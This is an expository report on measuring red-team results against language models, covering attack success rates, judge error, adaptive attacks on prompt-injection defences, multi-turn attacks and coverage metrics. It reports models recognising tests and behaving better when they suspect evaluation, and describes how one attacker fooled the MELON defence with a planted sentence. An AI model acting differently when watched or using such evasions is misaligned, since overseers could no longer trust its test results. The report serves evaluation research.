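Researchers usually take their goals from a published list. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that AdvBench, a list of 520 goals, was reused most often.

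Some lists contain goals that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 questions from a large comparison of jailbreaks, all meant to break an AI provider's rules. One was how adult content creators manage their online presence. Without any jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the questions counted as successful attacks, depending on the model. The comparison also reported that jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten questions behind that claim.

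A fixed list of goals, like a scanner's stored prompts, can also make a model look safer than it is if the developer has trained on it. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) prefer to give the attacker a written policy and let it find its own violations. That makes memorisation less useful, but two attackers may then pursue goals of different difficulty, which makes their ASRs harder to compare.

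### The attempt budget

An attack that works on 1% of independent tries has about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, so a tester can raise the attack success rate by trying more often.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The reported ASR was 89% for the authors' own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient search. The authors had collected 392 replies to each request for their own method and selected the most promising one, but had collected only one reply per request for GCG. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would give a 98% chance of at least one success.

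In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked a small Llama 2 model the 160 questions without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. The harmless questions on the list inflate both figures. Still, anyone who tests a new jailbreak with 50 tries per question should first show that it beats asking the plain question 50 times.

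The 63% calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. These assumptions often fail. For example, 100 goals might have an average success rate of 1% per try. If each goal has a 1% chance, 100 tries at each will reach about 63 goals. If tries at one goal always succeed and tries at the other 99 never do, 100 tries at each will reach only one. Both cases have the same average single-try ASR, so that average alone isn't enough to work out the hundred-try figure.

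Repeating a prompt also adds nothing when the target always gives the same reply to it. An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts, as Wallace and colleagues found at OpenAI. On a live service, however, an attacker may lose its account after twenty suspicious messages.

The safest course is to measure the ASR at several budgets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) did so with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and defender. As defender, Argon was the most robust model in the study, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the maximum budget.

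### The judge

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With one attempt per goal, the reported ASR will on average be

$$R = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. Then the reported success rate is $R = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.067$, or 6.7%. This is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. Failures outnumber successes 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on failures produces many false alarms.

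If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the equation recovers the true figure:

$$\alpha = \frac{R - f}{t - f}$$

Here that gives $0.017/0.85 = 0.02$. The formula is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for errors in medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges and adds a confidence interval.

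In practice, the tester must estimate $t$ and $f$ from a sample of replies that people have labelled. Suppose the sample contains 100 failures and the judge happens to flag seven of them instead of five. The corrected ASR is then $-0.4\%$, which is impossible. A properly calculated confidence interval would show that the sample was too small to correct a rate this low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance of the corrected figure grows as $1/(t-f)^2$. Other things being equal, halving the gap between $t$ and $f$ quadruples the variance.

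Real judges disagree a good deal. Wan and colleagues used GCG to attack two older Llama models, then gave the same 1,040 replies to eight judges from published papers. The judges included a program that looks for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers and four versions of a prompt for GPT-4o. Across the two models, the judges' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a person's labels gave 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The classifier from the HarmBench test suite gave Llama 2 the higher ASR, but OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher one, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

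The moderation tool flagged 5.6% of all replies as harmful, close to the person's 4.6%. But the person had counted only 13 of the tool's 58 flagged replies as harmful, and the tool missed 35 others that the person had counted. An ASR can thus be nearly right because false positives and missed harmful replies happen to cancel out, and there is no reason to expect them to do so on the next model.

The scoring cutoff matters too. When one GPT-4o judge rated replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. (The human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, so they are a reference point and not the truth.)

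Some of the disagreement was about what counted as harm. In one case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, and two other judges treated it as parody. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

An accurate judge can also measure the wrong thing. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) asked ten models to run an online marketplace scam in which a seller takes a fee in advance. Eight would carry on the conversation. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and a GPT model seldom refused, so all three would have scored badly on a count of refusals. They did better when scored on whether the buyer came to harm.

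### When two ASRs are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, both rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which rules out comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply. They liken that mismatch to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Second, both rates must be valid measurements of those quantities, which requires suitable goals and a sound judge.

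Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. In one of their examples, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of replies from each correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first model and misses more successful ones on the second. The same problem could easily arise when comparing attacks. For instance, GCG's gibberish suffixes may draw confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

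These conditions rule out many comparisons between papers, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Comparisons within one experiment are safer but still need checking. With each of Wan's eight judges, an attack that edits a model's internal workings beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points. That gap is large enough to hold even with a bad judge, but a three-point gap between two models may not be.

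### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The choice of attacker can make the largest difference to an ASR. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the designers had originally reported ASRs near zero, but they had typically used fixed lists of old attacks or general search programs that took no account of the defence.

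The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. They could use gradient search, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, or a search program in which a language model rewrites earlier attacks. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could work at all, not how much computing power it would take to break.

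| How the defence works | Defence | ASR of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
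| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

An attacker who knew how the defence MELON works was able to exploit its design. MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's task and once with a request only to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. The attacker added a sentence telling any program that was only summarising to ignore the planted instructions. The agent then misbehaved only in the first run, so MELON raised no alarm.

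Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so faulty judges are unlikely to explain the results. But they tested the defences on different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. For the filters, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally would not. In one set of scenarios, human contestants beat every defence they faced while the search program managed 69%, but the human figure pools the efforts of hundreds of people. The study shows that a near-zero ASR on old attacks is poor evidence of security. The defences may still be useful, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

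Later work mostly supports them, though with smaller numbers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the twelve defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the highest ASR for each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the increase was only 11.5 points. The attacker in these tests saw only the outcome of each attempt, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Exact replication is difficult because, as the *Agent Swarms* paper points out, few researchers have published adaptive attackers that others can run.

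Defences outside the model may do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models secrets to protect and ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. However, although a program can easily search a reply for a known secret, no such search exists for instructions on making a poisonous gas.

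Other outside defences use fixed rules to limit an agent's actions. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* argued that nobody yet knew whether these defences would survive a strong adaptive attack. It proposed a standard test in which the attacker knows the rules. Testers would also report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks the user for approval, because a defence could block every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything.

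Even an adaptive attacker may overlook a method that works. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, faking the structure of a conversation, the model withstood the attack in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not use it enough. An accurately measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve with the same budget.

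A stronger attack is not always a better test. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack with a 90% success rate against both safe and unsafe models doesn't help distinguish them.

### Conversations

Many tests send a single message and judge the reply. An Anthropic paper on building better safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026, argued that such tests miss harm that develops gradually. Kumari describes one of the paper's examples in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user says that a recently widowed relative would like to meet a financially secure partner and asks for help. Each question sounds kind, so a judge who sees only one question and its answer would find nothing to object to, but together the questions amount to planning a romance scam.

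Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, so that each message can respond to the target's last reply. The target fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule is sensible for a product, where one bad reply can cause harm, but it makes the score depend on the length of the conversation. Long transcripts also need careful judges, and Anthropic warns that an AI judge may pass a harmful reply because it includes a safety warning. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company also wants testers to measure how often models reject harmless requests. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score well if testers counted only refusals, even though it would fail a person in crisis.

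Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with both single messages and conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the ASR for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single messages to 73% in conversations. The ASR for Anthropic's Claude models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. The ASR for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high level on single messages to about 8% in conversations, the lowest of all the models. A buyer who looked only at single-message scores would have ranked the models wrongly. Cisco also found that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its ASR in conversations from 88% to 43%.

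Part of the increase may be due to the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 2.74% on single messages to 24.68% in conversations. But at least one of ten independent tries at 2.74% would succeed about 24% of the time, without any conversation. A tester could measure what the conversation itself adds by comparing one seven-message conversation with seven separate messages pursuing the same goal. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, partly addresses this by running the same 1,300 scenarios separately at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns. That shows how risk changes with length, though a longer conversation still gives the model more chances to fail.

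### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. But a target model may notice the test and change its behaviour, as Anthropic found with Petri. This problem is called test recognition or evaluation awareness.

Even a small clue can make a model suspect a test. In nine conversations in the marketplace scam study, Claude Opus noted in its reasoning that a payment address ended in "example.com", a domain reserved for examples, and suspected a simulation. The models that suspected a test were mostly the ones that declined to take part in the scam, so the researchers think the safety results may be slightly inflated. Another possible explanation is that a model that thinks harder about a request may be more likely both to notice the address and to refuse.

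Researchers usually measure test recognition by counting how often a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. This probably undercounts it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report, but disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment had been. It thought test recognition might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

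Test recognition weakens clean results most. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. It will pass at least half the time, however many cases the test contains. A safe model can at best pass every time, so a clean result can at most double the odds that the model is safe. Kaur makes the general point that when a model adopts one strategy for the whole test, the cases are no longer independent, and adding more cannot raise this limit. If the model instead recognises cases one at a time, say 80% of them, a clean result on 500 cases provides about as much evidence as one on 100 cases that it did not recognise.

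Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, but it is not conclusive either, because a model may act out a scenario it treats as fiction.

More realistic tests should help with both problems. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes two changes to Petri, Anthropic's auditing agent: giving the target real instructions and tools, and criticising and revising drafts of the auditor's messages. Together, these changes tripled the rate at which Petri's audits won comparisons for realism and substantially reduced how often targets said, unprompted, that they suspected a test. Some of those targets may still have suspected a test without writing it down.

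## Measuring how much of the attack space a test has covered

An ASR describes only the attacks that a tester tried, and an attack that nobody thought of may be enough to break the target. Testers therefore also report coverage, the share of possible attacks that a test includes. But nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a language model from which to calculate that share, because almost anything a person can write might be an attack.

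Damianakis and Psounis express the danger of an incomplete list as an inequality. Suppose attacks fall into a set of classes $C$, and let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best available attack of class $c$. An attacker can pick whichever class works best, so the target is only as robust as its lowest $R_c$. A test that tries only some of the classes, $S$, measures

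$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

Leaving an attack class out of a test can make the target look safer than it is, but never less safe. Damianakis and Psounis list six classes and report that the test suites researchers usually use for agent defences contain only two to four of them.

"Reached" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a test tried a technique or that the technique worked. Someone deciding whether to trust the shop's agent needs to know everything the testers tried, including what failed, while someone collecting attacks to train the agent on needs to know what worked. Most of the coverage figures below count only successes, so a low figure may mean that the test was narrow or that the target was robust.

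### Lists, grids, triples and distances

The simplest measure is the share of a taxonomy's categories in which the tester found at least one working attack. Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, their own taxonomy of prompt injections, which has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It sorts attacks by how their text is built. Attacks in one class disguise who wrote the text, and its sub-techniques include fake error messages. Attacks in other classes make the text hard for filters to read, give the model reasons to comply, or dictate the form of its reply.

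A tester can raise such a score without further testing by reporting it at a broader level. In its widest search, the researchers' attack program, AutoPI, covered 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. Combining several techniques in one attack also raises the score. AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks for agents, includes a fixed attack text that alone covers three of the six classes. A technique that worked once also counts the same as one that worked 600 times.

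Testers can sort attacks into a grid of combinations, such as risk by strategy, and report the share of cells filled. Quality-diversity search already uses such a grid to keep its attacks varied. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant agents that keep memory files between tasks. Its grid crosses 9 risks, such as stolen passwords, with 12 attack strategies, which makes 108 cells. The paper found that an attack generator without guidance concentrates on a few familiar cells, so its program shows the generator which cells still have few attacks. The first 500 successful attacks filled more than 95 cells when the harmful instruction was already in the agent's memory, and more than 65 when the attack had to put it there first.

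A single success, however weak, is enough to mark a cell as covered, so a lenient judge raises the score. The designer also chooses the rows and columns, and if some combinations make no sense, the score can't reach 100%. A program that credits each attack to its intended cell will also count some attacks in the wrong place. When Damianakis and Psounis had successful attacks relabelled from their text alone, only 73% of those from AutoPI's sweep of the list showed the sub-technique that the program had specified.

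*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts unique triples of consequence, method and environment, where the environment is the place the attacker plants the text. For the shop, one triple might be "customer data emailed out, fake courier instruction, delivery note". The same trick in a product review would count as a second triple, but rewording the delivery note would not add one. The paper's program, also called ASPIRE, generates many of the consequences and methods as it runs, so the result is a count, not a share of the attack space. Using finer categories easily inflates that count. For example, splitting "fake courier instruction" into "fake instruction from a driver" and "fake instruction from a depot" would count one vulnerability twice.

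He and colleagues also measure how evenly the successes fall across categories. If a share $p_k$ of the successes falls in category $k$, and there are $K$ categories, two common measures are

$$H = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

$H$ is the normalised Shannon entropy, which is 1 when every category has the same share. $D$ is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. Suppose a tester finds 20 successes with four kinds of consequence. If there are five of each kind, $H$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.75. If 17 are of one kind and the other three kinds have one each, $H$ falls to 0.42 and $D$ to 0.27, although the test has still reached all four kinds.

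The last measure needs no list of categories. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For $m$ attacks with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the average distance is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)\bigr)$$

The average distance between attacks is 0 if they are all identical. It can detect kinds of variety that nobody has named, but it also picks up irrelevant differences. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which attackers trained for diversity raised their scores by changing capital letters and adding pointless opening words. Two delivery notes built the same way will also count as different if one is written to get addresses and the other to get refunds, so Damianakis and Psounis replace each attack's goal with a placeholder before measuring. Average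 distance has no natural maximum that would mean "everything covered", so it shows how varied the attacks were but not what they missed.

### AutoPI

In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis tested whether a program that works through a list of attack techniques finds more kinds of attack than programs built to succeed as often as possible. The list-based program, AutoPI, first tries a fixed attack in each scenario. It then has a language model write one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques, and rewrites each failed attack up to three times using a judge's comments. It stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario.

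The test used AgentDojo's 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. AutoPI succeeded at least once with 31 of the 34 techniques (91%), while none of the three rival attackers covered more than 65%. The rival with the highest ASR was trained by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 84.1% of the scenarios, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI using the same amount of compute. But the rival covered only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim to authority.

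Much of the difference comes from the choice of search method. Given the same 529 attempts, a version of AutoPI that only reworked the fixed attack broke 67% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques.

AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list of techniques used to score its coverage, so its high score could be a product of the set-up. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in several ways. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every attacker's successes without knowing which program had written them, and a label counted if two runs agreed. The researchers also compared equal numbers of successes, because a larger collection will usually contain more techniques. With 98 successes from each program, AutoPI's lead over the best rival shrank from nine techniques to two and a half (22.9 against 20.4).

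AutoPI had a slightly higher embedding distance than its rival PIMiner under one embedding model (0.47 against 0.45), but PIMiner scored higher under another. When the researchers left out scenarios that the fixed attack could break, AutoPI clearly led on both embedding distance and the number of techniques covered. On a second test suite, with only eight successes from each program, PIMiner covered about 17 techniques and AutoPI about nine. PIMiner uses about five techniques per attack and AutoPI fewer than two, which greatly affects the technique count in so small a sample.

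The labelling may have slightly favoured AutoPI, because a safety filter blocked some labelling requests, which removed 10% of PIMiner's successes on the main test and almost none of AutoPI's. Against the most robust target, Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI covered five classes and the best rival covered four, but each figure is based on about six successes.

Working through a list probably finds more kinds of attack than aiming for successful attacks does, at least against a target that is fairly easy to break. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The 91% coverage figure also depends on the length of the list, which will grow. If researchers added six techniques next year and a rerun of AutoPI got none of them to work, its coverage would drop to 78% with no change in the program or the target. Three techniques that never worked for AutoPI, including emotional appeals, did work for a rival,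 so a gap in coverage is not evidence that the target resists the missing technique.

Variety also matters because developers train models on the attacks that red teams find. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* describes a case where the attacks added to training mostly followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

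### More successes or more kinds of success

ASPIRE (He and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares two ways to search. The program's "explore" expert proposes tests of consequences and routes it has not yet confirmed, while its "exploit" expert repeats and extends what looks promising. Each expert ran alone, and then both ran together, against an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The reported attack success rate (ASR) is the share of individual tests that succeeded, not the share of goals reached.

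| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A buyer who compared the first two searches by ASR would choose the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The gap is partly due to the test's design, because the exploit expert working alone could use only the candidates from an initial survey of the agent. But any tester who starts with a few attacks that work and keeps refining them is limited in the same way.

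The two measures can also rank defences differently. MELON reduced ASPIRE's ASR only from 52.4% to 51.0%, while PIGuard reduced it to 42.0%. Yet Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PIGuard only 12.5%. Which defence did better depends on whether the shop cares more about reducing successful attacks or removing unique vulnerabilities.

ASPIRE's final map distinguishes confirmed vulnerabilities from partial successes, failures and untested combinations. He et al. do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security. They record where it stopped, for example whether the agent never read the planted text or read it and declined to act. They also report reaching 98.4% of the agents' tools and all the places where an outsider could plant text. These totals are much more certain than the number of techniques on a list, because an agent's builder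 knows which tools the agent has.

Hu and colleagues evaluate Jailbreak-Zero, their attacker that works from written policies, with three measures besides ASR. They count a policy as covered if more than 10% of the attacks generated for it succeed, after near-copies are removed. Diversity is the number of separate topics among a sample of up to 1,000 successful attacks, averaged over the policies. Fidelity uses a small language model trained on real users' prompts to compare how predictable the attacks are with how predictable the real prompts are. A higher score means the attacks look more like something a user might type.

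The researchers tested an attacker based on Gemma 3 against Llama 3.1, using 14 policies. They then trained the attacker on its own successful attacks, selected in different ways.

| Attacker | Policies covered | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
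| Same, with similar attacks removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Same as third row, plus natural wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Similar attacks removed, plus natural wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the ASR but reduced the number of topics and made the attacks less like real prompts. Removing similar attacks from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics, but reduced the number of policies by one and the ASR by a few points. The last attacker beats the untrained one on every measure, so training can improve all of them at once. Among the trained attackers, though, a gain on one measure always comes with a loss on another.

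Under the 10% threshold, a policy for which 900 of 10,000 attacks succeed counts as "not covered", which a reader could easily take to mean the model is safe there. The threshold also lets a tester gain coverage by raising the attack success rate on one policy from 9% to 11%, but not by finding the first successful attack on another.

### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Reinforcement learning worsens the trade-off between success and variety over time, because it rewards an attacker for repeating what worked. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the obvious remedy, a reward for being unlike earlier attacks, loses its effect as the history of attacks grows. The paper proposes looser ways of combining the two aims.

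In November 2026, Tava tried to replicate an earlier finding that attackers lose diversity when they train alongside a defender. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals. Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks for the same goal and divided it by the figure for the untrained attacker. He decided in advance to count the attacker as less diverse if this ratio and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacks were still succeeding.

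After 12 rounds of training, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. The share of goals for which the first attack succeeded had risen from 0–4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

Diversity declined unevenly. In two runs it first rose, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, and no run met the criterion at the planned checks after rounds 4 and 8. Tava decided to stop after round 12, partly for budget reasons, after he had seen all three intervals fall below 0.75. Stopping at such a moment can make a fluctuating measure look more stable than it is, so Tava calls his intervals nominal. One run had earlier dropped to 0.66 and recovered to 0.83 within two updates. The final check used new attacks, but they came from the same attackers and pursued the same goals.

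Length also complicates the result, because the attacks grew during training to as much as about twice their original length, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the ratios rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and all three intervals extended above 0.75. The intervals still stay below 1, so some narrowing very probably occurred, but the loss may be closer to 30% than to 40%. The experiment had no comparison run with an unchanging defender, so it cannot show whether training the attacker and defender together caused the narrowing.

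The ratio also conceals large differences between the runs. The first and third had nearly identical embedding ratios, but by the end of the first, 79% of the successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while in the third no approach accounted for more than 32%. To know which tricks the attacker had stopped using, a developer would need labels for each attack's approach as well as embedding distances.

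### Estimating what nobody found

A tester who finds no failures can at least say how common failures might still be. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. Zero failures in 3,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. For a service with 10 million uses, that result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to a single failure would take about 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

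The bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose one customer in a thousand is trying to attack the shop's agent. A sample of 3,000 ordinary conversations would contain about three attacks, too few to show much about how the agent handles them. Attackers also do not choose their messages at random, and will repeat any that work. The upper bound also rises if the judge misses failures. If it detects only 60% of them, the bound becomes 0.17%, or nearly 17,000 failures.

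When testers do find faults, the overlap between two of them gives a clue to how many remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one tester finds 40 faults in the shop's systems, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's faults. If she also found half of all the faults, there must be about 60:

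$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults each tester found, and $m$ is the number they both found. Together the testers have found 50 different faults, so about ten remain.

This capture–recapture estimate assumes that a fault on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. In practice it usually is more likely, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. If the shop has 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and each tester finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 40 faults. On average, 25 will be on both lists, and the formula gives 64 when the true number is 100. Testers with the same training and scanner will overlap even more, and the estimate leaves out faults that neither could find.

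The opposite error occurs when one tester takes the chat window and the other takes the web server, because they will share few findings and the estimate will be far too high. Scattered findings, like those that several testers reported from one university network, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers divided their time. For AI models, it is also hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same fault, and someone who counts every wording separately will find almost no overlap.

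The Good–Turing estimate uses a single tester's results. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking, and it estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a program has made 200 successful attacks on the shop's agent, and six kinds of trick appear only once among them, the chance that its next success will use a new trick is about 6/200, or 3%. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. This estimate can help a tester decide when another day of searching is no longer worthwhile.

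Even when the chance of finding a new trick is only 3%, the program may have found far fewer than 97% of the tricks, because hundreds of rare ones could share that 3%. The estimate also describes only what this program would find if it continued in the same way. If an attacker had narrowed to one trick, its $f_1$ would be near zero and the formula would correctly predict that it would find little new, even though a different attacker might break the agent immediately.

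When every test has passed, neither the overlap of two testers nor the Good–Turing estimate helps. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead estimates how likely the model is to give a forbidden reply to each prompt. If a prompt has a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing instructions for making a poison, a tester who runs it once will almost certainly record a pass. The researchers looked at the prompts with the highest probabilities and found that the maximum grew in a regular way as they added prompts. They could then extrapolate how likely the worst prompt would be to draw a forbidden reply in a set up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

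This method improves on the rule of three, which doesn't account for how close each test came to failing. But it still works only if future prompts come from the same kind of source as the test prompts. It can forecast what will happen when many more people ask similar questions, but it cannot predict that someone will invent a new jailbreak.

### Coverage of a network

For some things, network testers have a more reliable total to measure coverage against. The simplest measure is the share of hosts, meaning the computers and other devices on the network, that a tester has scanned. A tester who has the address range can try every address in it, and the owner can compare the results with its inventory. The inventory may be incomplete, because staff connect devices without telling anyone and companies forget old servers. A scan can also miss flaws in the hosts it covers. A scan of the online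 shop would have counted the web server as covered without detecting that anyone could see strangers' orders by changing a number.

A more demanding measure is the share of attack paths tried. An attack path is a sequence of steps, such as from a phishing email to an employee's laptop, then to an administrator's password, and then to the customer database. Software can map these connections from the network's records of accounts and permissions. But the number of paths grows very quickly. If an intruder can move from each computer to ten others, there are up to 10,000 four-step routes from one starting point. Most share the same few links, so a percentage of all paths would be of little use. It is more useful to know whether the tester reached the database and which link would have to be removed to prevent that.

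The usual list of attack techniques is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It contains more than 200 techniques that analysts have seen real intruders use, grouped by purpose, such as getting in, moving between computers or taking data out. Each has a number and a description, so a red team can record which ones it used and the defenders can record which ones they noticed. MITRE also keeps a similar list, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

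ATT&CK is a good common vocabulary but a poor measure of completeness. Techniques are added after someone has caught an intruder using them, so the list lags behind the most skilled attackers. Many entries will not apply to a given organisation. A red team testing an online shop may learn more from trying the 30 techniques favoured by criminals who rob such shops than from working through 150 to raise its coverage percentage. The European Central Bank's framework for testing banks also bases tests on the attackers a bank is likely to face.

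The entries are also very broad. ATT&CK's "Exploit Public-Facing Application" technique covers any attack on a weakness in an internet-facing program. A tester could try one old exploit on the shop's web server, see it fail, and mark the technique as tested without ever changing the order number in the address.

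## Human attackers: contests, bounties and unsolicited testing

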